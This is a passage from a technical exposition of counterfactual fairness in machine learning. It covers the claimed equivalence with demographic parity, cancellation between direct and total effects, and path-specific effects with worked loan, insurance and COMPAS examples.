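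In practice, builders have to estimate the counterfactual incomes. Zhou and colleagues show that if these estimates are off by at most ε, and the unconstrained prediction changes by at most L per unit of X, then the average absolute change remaining is at most L × ε. Here L is 2, so an error of up to 0.1 in the counterfactual incomes would leave an average change of at most 0.2 points.

### Does it reduce to equal rates across groups?

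Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which for loan decisions means equal approval rates. An auditor can check it by comparing men's and women's records, without a causal model. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, an auditor could test for it without structural equations.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are basically equivalent, with a theorem for each direction. To show that counterfactual fairness implies parity, they assume that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. If that attribute is sex, men and women then have the same mix of background factors. If switching sex also changes nobody's prediction, the two groups must have the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity.

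For the converse, they start with any predictor that satisfies parity and define the estimate of the person's background factor to be its output. A new predictor then returns this factor. The factor is independent of A because the original predictor satisfied parity, and intervening on A does not change it because nothing in the new model makes it depend on A. The new predictor is therefore counterfactually fair in that model, and its outputs are the same as the original's.

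The model (1 − 2A)(X − A) satisfies parity, since its output is U when A = 0 and −U when A = 1, and U and −U have the same bell curve. For the individual with U = 0.4 and A = 1, the output is −0.4, which the construction would treat as a fixed fact about this person. But under the equation X = A + U, the same person's output would have been 0.4 with A = 0. The construction makes the predictor fair only by replacing the original causal model with a new one.

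Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that earlier work had shown parity to be insufficient once the causal model is fixed, and that their theorem covers the case where they may choose the model. Silva replies that the choice isn't free, because background factors are supposed to describe how a person's record came about, and a convenient distribution doesn't make a quantity a cause of someone's income. The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics, but Silva is right about the definition, which concerns the causes that operate in the world. If the causal model could be made to fit the predictor, any predictor with equal group rates would pass.

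*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that could admit men and women at equal rates by choosing only women who had faced fewer barriers. Admissions would satisfy parity, but women who had faced more barriers would still lose out.

The first theorem is correct under its assumption, but the assumption can fail. Suppose a lender's model uses only the region where an applicant's grandparents lived, which is associated with the applicant's race but not influenced by it. The model is counterfactually fair by the sufficient condition above, but its approval rates can still differ by race. Silva adds that versions of counterfactual fairness restricted to certain causal paths have no simple connection with parity either.

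In some special cases parity is enough for counterfactual fairness. If X = A + U and the model is linear, αA + βX, the outputs are βU for women and α + β(1 + U) for men. These have the same distribution only if α = −β, and the output is then βU for everyone, which is counterfactually fair. This result depends on the equation for X and on the model being linear. The nonlinear model (1 − 2A)(X − A) is a counterexample.

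Despite the dispute, auditors can use parity as a test that works in one direction. When no hidden common cause links the attribute to the inputs, a failure of parity refutes counterfactual fairness, whatever the equations are. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of graduate admissions in which sex can affect both the choice of department and the admission decision.

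Rosenblatt and Witter applied such tests to the law school data. The Level 2 estimate of knowledge passed (p = 0.95). The Level 3 residuals, which should have been independent of race and sex, failed (p = 0.013 for the GPA and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the LSAT). They concluded that Level 3 is counterfactually fair in theory but violates parity. Silva objects that this claim is meaningless if the causal model is wrong. The Level 3 equations assume independent residuals, so the more natural conclusion is that they do not fit the law school data.

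Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the accuracy of the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors with that of a much simpler method, which gives each student the same rank in the whole population as they have within their own group. Two variants of this method had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3. The simple method keeps the order of students within each group, while the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter regard a stable order as a condition for trust. Silva replies that first-year grades are so noisy that different predictors will rank students differently anyway, and that it is unclear why a fair predictor should preserve an unfair one's order.

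*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result, despite the reply, and lists counterfactual fairness as having the same defects as parity. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) makes a narrower and more defensible claim that, under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness is the same as parity among people who share the value of a variable V, which the method recovers from each person's record. In the running example, V would be U. The model (1 − 2A)(X − A) satisfies parity when an auditor compares all men with all women, but not when the auditor compares men and women with the same U.

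### Different equations behind the same data

Even the running example's verdict that X − A is fair depends on something no data could confirm. The equation X = A + U says that each person would have the same background factor as a man and as a woman. Silva's counterexample drops this assumption. Translated into the running example, each person has two factors, U₀ and U₁, with

X = U₀ if A = 0, and X = 1 + U₁ if A = 1

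Both factors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and their correlation across people is ρ. If ρ = 1, the two factors are equal and the model reduces to X = A + U. If ρ is lower, some things that raise a person's income as a man, such as an introduction through a men-only club, would not have raised it as a woman.

Each person has only one value of A, so nobody observes both U₀ and U₁ for the same person. The records look the same for every value of ρ. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would reveal only one of the two factors per person, so it would not help.

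For the individual with A = 1 and X = 1.4, U₁ is 0.4. U₀ then has mean 0.4ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The table shows how the outputs of two models would have changed if A had been 0.

| Correlation ρ | X if A had been 0 | Output of X − A | Output of (1 − 2A)(X − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.4 | −0.4 → 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 on average, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.4 → uncertain | −0.4 → uncertain |
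| −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 → −0.4 | −0.4 → −0.4 |

If ρ = 1, only the first model is counterfactually fair, and if ρ = −1, only the second is. A correlation of −1 is hard to believe, because it means that the people who would earn unusually much as men are exactly those who would earn unusually little as women. A value like 0.8 is quite plausible, but then neither model is counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues noted in 2017 that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, including data from experiments. They therefore advise treating a causal model that has passed all available tests as a provisional conjecture. Two people who accept different models can reach opposite verdicts about the same predictor without either making a mistake. Álvarez (2026) describes this situation formally for several fairness criteria in *Implementing Causal Perception*.

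The weaker versions of "no total effect" require fewer assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if A is as good as randomly assigned, the distribution of outputs among people with A = a is the same as the distribution under do(A = a). An auditor can then test the average and distributional versions by comparing groups, whatever the value of ρ. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) aims for fairness under interventions rather than for individuals, so it requires only a partly known graph whose nodes are clusters of variables.

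### Reporting a range instead of one answer

Researchers who still want a claim about individuals can calculate it under many causal models and report how much the answer varies. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) does this by varying the causal graph. The method draws repeated samples from the training data and searches for causal graphs consistent with each sample. For each graph found, it fits the equations, computes each person's counterfactual record and counts how many of the model's decisions change. The auditor doesn't have to supply a graph, but can rule out particular arrows.

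The first test of the method used 1,000 synthetic records with a protected attribute A and two other features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers received only X₁ and X₂. For logistic regression, the table gives the share of negative predictions that would have become positive if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| Restriction on the graph | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
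| X₁ and X₂ do not influence A | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

The classifier and the data are the same in every row. The second and third intervals are both fairly narrow but do not overlap, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the restriction behind it is correct.

Valério and colleagues also used court records from Broward County, Florida, a standard dataset for studying COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They trained three classifiers of their own without race as an input. They then switched white defendants' race to African-American, assuming that race, age and sex can influence a defendant's criminal record but not the reverse. Depending on the classifier, the switch changed between 26.5% and 42.2% of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend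 to predictions that they would.

For one of the three, the 95% interval ran from 28.8% to 28.8%. This understates the uncertainty, because the interval reflects only the variation among the graphs and samples. It doesn't account for possible errors in the method's assumptions that there are no hidden common causes and, on these data, that the equations are linear.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that allows for hidden common causes and assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It works for variables with a limited number of values, for which a hidden factor needs only finitely many values to reproduce any pattern in the data (for instance, 17 for four connected yes-or-no variables). The method samples many combinations of hidden factors and equations that fit the data, calculates the effect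 in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects.

The price of weaker assumptions is wider ranges. Rho and colleagues examined the COMPAS scores themselves and asked how the probability of a high score would have changed for female defendants if they had been male:

| Prior offences | Current charge | Change in probability of a high score (percentage points) |
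|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | +8 to +47 |
| Two or fewer | Felony | −6 to +31 |
| More than two | Misdemeanour | −36 to +7 |
| More than two | Felony | −41 to −2 |

Two of the four ranges include zero, so the effect could be in either direction. Of the other two, one is entirely positive and the other entirely negative, so the average over all women could be small even if the effect is large for some of them.

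Rho and colleagues report that race has an effect of exactly zero on the COMPAS score, even though African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. The effect is zero because their graph, which they built using a search algorithm and their own background knowledge, has no causal path from race to the score. In that graph, the whole gap comes from hidden common causes. COMPAS therefore counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race but is far from demographic parity. This is possible because hidden common causes violate the assumption of Rosenblatt and Witter's first theorem. Rho and colleagues still argue that the gap should count as unfair.

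Valério and colleagues trained classifiers that differ from the COMPAS score, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But the two groups also made nearly opposite assumptions about the same court records. One group allowed race to influence a defendant's prior record and excluded hidden common causes, while the other relied on hidden common causes and left out any causal path from race. If race affects how often the police arrest someone, and prior arrests raise the score, then the graph that gave the zero effect is missing a path.

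## Why removing one effect can require the other

In a linear model that uses X but not A, A affects the prediction only through X, so it has a total effect but no direct effect. To remove the total effect and keep X, the builder has to add A as an input, creating a direct effect that cancels the effect through X.

In the running example, where X = A + U, the model f = X has a direct effect of A of 0 and a total effect of 1. The model f = X − A has a direct effect of −1, because editing the entry for A from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Its total effect is 0, because changing A in the world also raises X by 1, which offsets the direct effect. This is called a cancellation, meaning that two or more non-zero effects add up to zero.

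The model X − A outputs U, which is independent of A. Among people who score 0.4 on this model, half have A = 1, as in the whole population. Among people who score 1.4 on f = X, about 71% have A = 1. The first model's output carries no information about A only because the model takes A as an input and subtracts its influence from X.

| | No total effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| **No direct effect** | f = 0 | f = X (total 1) |
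| **Direct effect** | f = X − A (direct −1) | f = X + A (direct 1, total 2) |

In the general linear model, the direct effect α and the total effect α + β are both zero only if both weights are zero, so a lender with no other inputs must accept at least one of the effects or give everyone the same score. Inputs that A does not influence would avoid the conflict, but they are rare. Nonlinear functions of X hardly help. Scoring applicants on the fractional part of X would produce neither effect, since adding 1 to X leaves it unchanged, but no lender would do this.

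### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the conflict using the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to choose a red car. People of one race are more likely to drive red cars for other reasons, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents than anyone else.

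For example, let A be race, U aggressiveness (with standard deviation 1) and X = A + U a score for how red the car is. Suppose each unit of U adds $100 to a driver's expected claims. Since U = X − A, expected claims equal 100X − 100A plus a constant. Least-squares regression minimises mean squared error, so with both X and A as inputs it finds the weights 100 and −100. If a driver's race had been different, the change in car colour would have moved the prediction by $100 and the entry for race would have moved it back by $100. The prediction is therefore counterfactually fair, although nobody designed the regression to be fair.

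Now suppose the insurer leaves out race. The regression weight on X is the covariance of X with expected claims divided by the variance of X:

100 × Var(U) / (Var(A) + Var(U)) = 100 / 1.25 = 80

The total effect of race is now $80. Drivers with A = 1 pay $80 more on average than drivers with A = 0, even though the two groups cost the insurer the same. The predictions are also less accurate, with a typical error of about $45. More generally, if X = pA + qU and expected claims are rU, regression on both inputs gives X a weight of r/q and A a weight of −pr/q, so A's direct effect again cancels its effect through X.

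The regression is fair only because race has no total effect on the real outcome. If drivers with A = 1 also had $30 more in expected claims for some other reason, the regression would give 100X − 70A, and the total effect of race would be $30. Race can also have a total effect on the prediction if X itself affects the outcome. Kusner and colleagues give the example of predicting arrests from race and neighbourhood. Segregation influences where people live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests, so a regression on both inputs reproduces the effect of race on arrests.

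*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) extends part of this result to nonlinear models. If a model takes the protected attribute as an input and predicts the average outcome correctly for every combination of inputs, the gap between the groups' average predictions equals the gap in their average outcomes. Without the attribute, the model's average predictions can differ between groups even when their average outcomes are the same.

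In one example, a model predicts whether students will pass a music exam. Half the men and half the women have high aptitude. High-aptitude students have a 95% chance of passing and low-aptitude students have a 5% chance, regardless of sex. The model receives only the result of an earlier test. All the high-aptitude men pass that test, but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students of either sex, 5% pass it. The best predictions from this test average 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women, even though both groups pass the music exam at the same rate. When the model also receives the student's sex, both averages are 0.5.

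This is a weaker guarantee than counterfactual fairness. Someone who would pass the earlier test as either sex gets a prediction of 0.907 as a man and 0.903 as a woman. Women who passed get lower predictions than they would from the model without sex (0.903 instead of 0.905), while women who failed get higher ones (0.14 instead of 0.10). In the red car example, the effects cancel for every driver because race shifts everyone's X by the same amount.

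### How leaving out a feature can create an indirect effect

Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs can also make the model misuse another input that was harmless before. In another example by Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers score job applicants who have a degree in either mathematics or statistics. They give 5 points for either degree, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians. A model trained to predict these scores from the degree alone gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4.

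In the reviewers' scores, sex had a direct effect of 2 points and no effect through the degree. Sex has no direct effect on the model's predictions, but being a man rather than a woman raises the average prediction by 0.72 points through the degree. The model lowers its prediction for a statistics degree only because more women study statistics. The causal graph doesn't show this, and someone who looked only at the graph might accept the path because a degree is a reasonable thing to consider.

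A builder could instead train the model with sex as an input and then enter the same value for every applicant. In this example, both degrees would get the same score, which removes both the direct and the indirect effect. In the red car model, however, the same method would increase the total effect of race from $80 to $100, because the weight on X would be 100 instead of 80.

### What an auditor would conclude

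Suppose an auditor can only flip the entry for sex and watch the output. The table shows the results for the two models from the beginning of this section, with X as income.

| | f = X | f = X − A |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the entry goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correct conclusion | A man and a woman with the same income get the same score | A man and a woman with the same income get different scores |
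| Wrong conclusion | The applicant's score would have been the same had their sex been different | The applicant's score would have been different had their sex been different |

An auditor who drew the wrong conclusion about X − A might recommend deleting the entry for sex. That would leave f = X and raise the total effect from 0 to 1.

Comparing real applicants instead of edited records leads to the same difficulty. In their supplementary material, Kusner and colleagues consider a prediction that is a multiple of U and compare people who have the same X but different values of A. In the running example, a man with an income of 1.4 has U = 0.4, and a woman with the same income has U = 1.4. The model X − A therefore gives her a score one point higher than his, even though neither person's score would have changed if their sex had been different. The scores differ because the two people have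 different background factors, as the woman needed a higher U to earn as much as the man despite the effect of sex on income.

Using X − A may still be unlawful. A lender that used it would fail the test from Carson's case, applied to sex. Cancellation also fits the rough description of disparate treatment in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), because the model takes a protected attribute as an input and treats people differently because of it.

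Confusing terminology makes these mistakes easier to make. Di Stefano and colleagues call the absence of a controlled direct effect "counterfactual fairness", so f = X meets their definition and X − A does not. Kusner and colleagues' definition gives the opposite results. A survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), describes an "Unfairness Score" as the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information changed and all other factors stayed fixed. If "all other factors" includes income, the score measures direct effects.

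Methods for building counterfactually fair predictors still often use the protected attribute. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one approach that combines predictions for the actual and the counterfactual person, as Zhou and colleagues do. Their best fair prediction in the earlier example, 1.5 + 2U, equals 1.5 + 2X − 2A, so A has a direct effect of −2 on it.

### When cancellation hides discrimination

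Plečko and Bareinboim regard cancellation as a flaw in counterfactual fairness. In their example, a company bases salaries on performance. Women perform one unit better than they would have as men, but the executive who sets the salaries adds one unit for men out of bias. The direct effect of being a man is +1, the effect through performance is −1, and the total effect is 0. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair, but the bias cancels the reward for her better performance.

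The arithmetic is the same as for the red car, with the signs reversed. In the insurance case, the entry for race corrects a misleading signal, since a red car is weaker evidence of aggressiveness when the driver belongs to the group that prefers red cars anyway. In the salary case, the bias takes away something the women earned. The total effect is zero in both cases, so it cannot show whether the influence through the mediator is acceptable, which is where they differ.

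Training a model to have equal average predictions across groups usually produces similar cancellations. Plečko and Bareinboim studied the most accurate linear predictor that meets this constraint in linear causal models with randomly drawn coefficients. They proved that the direct effect, the indirect effect and the association through common causes are almost never all zero in such a predictor. They also tested three standard methods for reducing the gap between groups on the COMPAS data. All three reduced the gap substantially but did not reliably remove the separate effects that made it up.

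### Cancelling the influence of a proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use cancellation to remove the influence of a proxy, a variable influenced by the protected attribute that is judged an unacceptable basis for the prediction. For example, an employer might want to ignore how much applicants speak the majority language at home (P), although this influences their score on a written test (X). Ethnicity (A) influences both. The test score and the model are

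X = aA + bP + N and f = w_P P + w_X X

where N stands for everything else that influences the test score. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Intervene to set P to a fixed value p, so that X = aA + bp + N.
2. Substitute this into the model: f = (w_P + b·w_X)p + w_X(aA + N).
3. Require that the output not depend on p, which means w_P + b·w_X = 0.

The weight on the proxy must therefore be w_P = −b·w_X, and the model becomes w_X(X − bP). If b = 0.5 and the weight on the test score is 2, the weight on the proxy must be −1. By design, the rule leaves in place any influence of ethnicity that does not pass through the proxy. If A itself replaces the proxy and b = 1, the rule produces the model X − A.

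Kilbertus and colleagues prove that unawareness, or leaving the proxy out of the model's inputs, is enough if the proxy influences none of the other inputs. It fails in the employer's case because the test score would still reflect the language spoken at home.

The rule also depends on a correct value for b, the causal effect of P on X. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against estimating it with an ordinary regression of X on P, because A influences both. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and P = A + noise, where the noise has variance ¼. The regression would give a slope of 1 instead of 0.5. With a weight of 2 on the test score, the employer would set the weight on the proxy to −2, and the proxy would have a total effect of −1.

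A builder may also want to keep some of the protected attribute's influence. Suppose a lender accepts the influence of sex (A) through working hours (E), which makes hours a resolving variable, but not through employers' pay decisions. Let income be X = A + 2E + N. Changing a man's sex while holding his hours fixed still changes his income by 1, so the output of a linear model that uses hours and income changes by its weight on income. Without access to sex, the model can prevent this only by setting that weight to zero.

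Dropping income also removes the acceptable influence that passes from sex to hours to income, along with everything the lender could have learned from N, such as the applicant's skill. The lender could still use hours directly. If the lender knew the applicant's sex, it could subtract only the unacceptable part, since X − A = 2E + N. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that, in general, a predictor that lacks access to the protected attribute cannot remove the unacceptable influence without also removing acceptable influence.

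### When the population changes

Outside designed systems, two effects rarely cancel exactly. Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data usually rely on the assumption that they don't, called faithfulness, and so treat independence between two variables as evidence that no arrow connects them. Given records of A and the output of X − A, such an algorithm would leave out the arrow between them because the two are independent. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors, because the builder chooses the weights to make the effects cancel.

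The population may change after training while the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the lender's model is X − A and the effect of sex on income falls from 1 to 0.8, so that X = 0.8A + U. The output is now 0.8A + U − A = U − 0.2A. The total effect of sex on the output has gone from zero to −0.2, so every man scores 0.2 lower than he would have as a woman. If the effect of sex on income is c, the total effect on the output is c − 1.

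| Effect of A on X | Total effect in f = X | Total effect in f = X − A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |

The direct effect of A is 0 for f = X and −1 for f = X − A in every row. A direct effect depends only on the function, so f = X will have none in any population until someone retrains or replaces the model. Whether X − A has a total effect also depends on the population, so an auditor has to check it again whenever the population changes.

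This fragility is not a good argument for leaving out A. After the coefficient falls to 0.8, A still has a much smaller total effect on X − A than on X. X − A is worse than X only if the coefficient falls below 0.5.

An auditor could detect the change by comparing the average scores of men and women. If U has a standard deviation of 1, about 400 records from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. But this check would miss effects that cancel out across applicants. Suppose the coefficient is 1.2 in half of all occupations and 0.8 in the other half, and men and women are equally common in both halves. The total effect is then +0.2 for half the applicants and −0.2 for the rest, but the overall averages for men and women are the same.

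Cancellation can also fail because the builder's causal model was wrong from the start. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how much hidden common causes can reduce a predictor's fairness. They build a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the background factors of different features are independent. They then allow these factors to be correlated up to a chosen limit and search for the correlations that make the predictor most unfair. They tested the method on the law school data and on a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. The predictors became less fair as the limit rose, but even with strong hidden common causes they lost less fairness than ordinary predictors, whether or not those used the protected attributes.

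## No effect along chosen paths

A rule against direct effects allows any influence that reaches the output through other inputs, and a rule against total effects allows none. Many people want something in between. An employer might accept that men score higher because they have more relevant experience, but not because the wording of their applications resembles that of a mostly male staff. A model meets this standard if sex has no effect on the score along the forbidden paths. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, leave the choice of those paths to policymakers, legal experts or the general public.

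### Passing the change along some arrows only

Holding a variable constant blocks every path through it. This can't isolate the effect along a path with mediators, because the variables on that path have to change. Pearl solved the problem by switching individual arrows on and off instead. For one individual and a change of A from a₀ to a₁, his construction has four steps:

1. Choose the arrows that may carry the change.
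2. Compute the value of every variable under A = a₀.
3. In each equation, including the predictive model's own function, replace every argument that arrives along an unchosen arrow with its value from step 2.
4. Set A to a₁, recompute everything downstream with the modified equations, and subtract the output under a₀.

The result is the path-specific effect. If the only chosen arrow runs straight from A to the output, all mediators keep their old values, which gives the natural direct effect. Choosing every arrow except that one gives the natural indirect effect, and choosing every arrow gives the total effect.

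Switching off an arrow can correspond to a real policy. Suppose a law forbids employers to ask about applicants' sex, and they have no other way to find out. Pearl points out that the indirect effect, estimated from data collected before the law, would predict the difference in hiring between the sexes that remains.

### Paths that cancel and paths that carry nothing

For the employer's model, let A be sex (1 for men, 0 for women), D a measure of experience and P a score for the wording of the application. N_D and N_P are background factors with mean zero, independent of A and of each other:

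D = 2A + N_D

P = A + N_P

f(A, D, P) = −A + D + P

For a woman with D = 0.3 and P = 0.5, the table shows the effect of changing A from 0 to 1 along different sets of paths. It compares f with a model that uses only experience.

| Paths that carry the change | A | D | P | Output of f | Change in f | Change in the model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Direct | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
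| Through P | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | +1 | 0 |
| Through D | 0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | +2 | +2 |
| Direct and through P | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | +2 | +2 |

If the employer accepts the path through D and forbids the other two, the forbidden paths have a joint effect of zero in both models. In f, each forbidden path has its own effect and the two cancel, while in the model D neither has any effect.

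"No effect along the forbidden paths" can therefore mean either no joint effect or no effect along each path. The difference matters to the employer because f, which equals D + N_P, uses the part of the wording score that sex does not influence, and that part may help to predict job performance. A linear model with no effect along each forbidden path would have to ignore P and lose that information. However, f would break a rule against direct use of sex, as X − A did.

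A joint effect of zero is enough to claim that the forbidden influences, taken together, leave everyone's score unchanged. If each path is objectionable in its own right, the effect along each one must be zero separately. Nabi and colleagues constrain the effect along the whole set of unfair paths, which allows effects along different paths to cancel.

Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, instead examine each path separately. Each step along a path has a derivative, the rate at which one variable changes with the one before it. They multiply these derivatives and require the product to be zero for all inputs and background factors. For f, the products are −1 for the direct path, 1 × 1 = 1 through P and 2 × 1 = 2 through D. They designed the criterion for continuous attributes such as age, for which comparing every pair of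 values would be impractical.

Checking one path at a time can also miss a joint effect. For the patient who takes aspirin only when treated, each path has no effect while the other is switched off. The criterion of Edström and colleagues would detect this interaction because it covers all inputs, not only the patient's starting point. They prove that if a prediction meets the criterion on every directed path from the attribute, the attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the prediction.

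### A variable that would need two values

In the employer's example, experience and wording do not influence each other. Suppose instead that a lender's model receives working hours and income. Sex influences both, and hours also influence income. There are three paths:

- sex → hours → score
- sex → income → score
- sex → hours → income → score

A regulator might accept the use of hours but object to the last path, because employers pay part-time staff less per hour. To compute the effect along that path, we put the hours the person would have worked if their sex had been different into the income equation, and the hours they work now into the score. The result depends on how these two values are related within the same person, and nobody can observe both.

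Pearl used this graph as an example of a path-specific effect that cannot be determined from data, even without hidden common causes. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that experiments cannot determine it either, by constructing two causal models that give the same results in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects.

Their example applies to the lender with small changes. Suppose people's income is above a threshold exactly when they work full time, and the lender approves anyone who works full time or has an income above the threshold. Each population below consists of three equally common types of people.

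| Share | Population 1: full time as a man? | Population 1: full time as a woman? | Population 2: full time as a man? | Population 2: full time as a woman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1/3 | yes | no | no | no |

In both populations, two thirds of people would work full time if they were men, and one third would if they were women. Assigning sex at random, if that were possible, would give identical results in both populations, and so would experiments that set people's hours or income.

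When sex changes from man to woman only along the path through hours and income, the entry for hours stays as it was for the man, while income responds to the hours the person would have worked as a woman. In Population 1, the people in the first row, a third of the population, gain approval through their income, so the approval rate rises from two thirds to 100%. In Population 2, this path has no effect on any decision, although the lender's rule and all possible experimental results are the same in both populations.

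Avin and colleagues call a variable like hours a recanting witness, because it behaves as if A had one value along one path and another value along another path. A variable R other than A is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of the following:

- a chosen path from A to R,
- a chosen path from R to the output,
- an unchosen path from R to the output.

If a recanting witness exists, then provably no set of experiments can determine the effect in general. If none exists and there are no hidden common causes, experiments can determine it.

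Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to estimate AZT's effect on survival with antibiotic use kept at its level without AZT. They can't, because pneumonia is a recanting witness, meaning that it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. They can estimate the effect with painkiller use held fixed in the same way, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers in this graph.

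Classifying paths as forbidden or allowed by their first arrow avoids the problem. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect without a recanting witness is equivalent to one that switches off only arrows leaving A. For instance, the regulator could accept every path that begins with sex → hours and forbid the direct path and the path sex → income → score, so that hours keep their old value everywhere.

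Nabi and colleagues give a formula for this kind of case. With e for hours, x for income and no hidden common causes, the average output after changing sex from a₀ to a₁ along the forbidden paths is

Σ f(a₁, e, x) × P(x | a₁, e) × P(e | a₀)

where the sum runs over all values of e and x. If a₀ stands for women, an auditor would take the women's hours, give each woman an income drawn from men who work the same hours, and run the model with "man" in the entry for sex. Subtracting the women's actual average output gives the joint effect along the forbidden paths.

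Formulas of this kind also need an assumption that no experiment can fully test. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) explains that identifying such effects requires certain variables to be independent across different counterfactual worlds. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) relaxes the separate assumption of no hidden common causes by using measured stand-ins for them.

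### Averages, joint effects and substitutes

Avin and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise in linear models. If the lender gave one point for full-time work and one for high income, the average effect along the path through hours and income would be −1/3 in both populations, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on which values of its parts occur together. The individual effects would still differ. In Population 1, a third of people would gain a point and the rest would lose one, while in Population 2, a third would lose a point and nobody would gain one.

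The joint effect of several paths can also be known when their separate effects are not. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studies a graph with the lender's three paths and a direct one. The joint effect of the two paths through hours is identifiable because hours take their new value everywhere when both paths are changed. With the lender's original approval rule, the approval rate falls from two thirds to one third in both populations, and only the split between the two paths is unknown.

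Le and colleagues evaluate recanting-twin effects as a substitute for the separate effects. In the lender's case, the entry for hours would come from a randomly chosen person instead of the applicant, so the lender would not need to know one person's hours under both sexes. The approval rate would then fall from 8/9 to 7/9, so the substitute effect is −1/9 in both populations. The actual effect is +1/3 in Population 1 and zero in Population 2.

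Across the simulated scenarios of Le and colleagues, the substitute had the opposite sign from the actual effect in 5% to 43% of settings. Opposite signs became less common as the correlation between the mediator's two counterfactual values rose. In the lender's example, this correlation is −1 in Population 1 and 0.5 in Population 2, and it cannot be learned from any data. The two kinds of effect agree if the outcome is linear in the two mediators, with no interaction between them.

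If a path carries no influence for anyone in any setting, the substitute is zero, so a reliable non-zero estimate shows that the path is active for someone in some setting. The path-specific effect can still be zero, as in Population 2.

### What running the model can show

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the causal model of a prediction as the causal model of the real decision with the last equation replaced by the predictor. Someone who can run the predictor on any input therefore knows the prediction model's last equation, but none of the others.

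For the employer's model f, editing a woman's record shows that the direct effect is −1. To find the effect through P, the auditor must also know how sex influences the wording of applications. The joint effect of the forbidden paths is zero only if that influence is exactly 1.

Model D is easier to check. We can query it to show that its output doesn't depend on the entries for A and P, which rules out an effect along either forbidden path, whatever the equation for P is. We still have to assume that wording doesn't influence the measure of experience, because if it did, sex could affect the score through wording and then experience.

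An error in the assumed graph can hide a large effect. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, measure the share of people whose decision changes when the protected attribute is changed along all the forbidden paths at once. They generated synthetic credit applicants with a direct effect of gender on approval. The share was 43.0% with the correct graph, but fell to 1.2% when they left out the arrow from gender to approval.

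An auditor who can run the model can avoid this mistake, because flipping the entry for gender would reveal a direct effect without any graph. A missing arrow between two features is more dangerous because querying the model would not reveal it.

### Gaps that come from common causes

All the paths so far start with an arrow out of A. Groups can also receive different outputs because something else influences both A and the output. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide the gap between two groups' average outputs into three parts, here with a₀ as the baseline:

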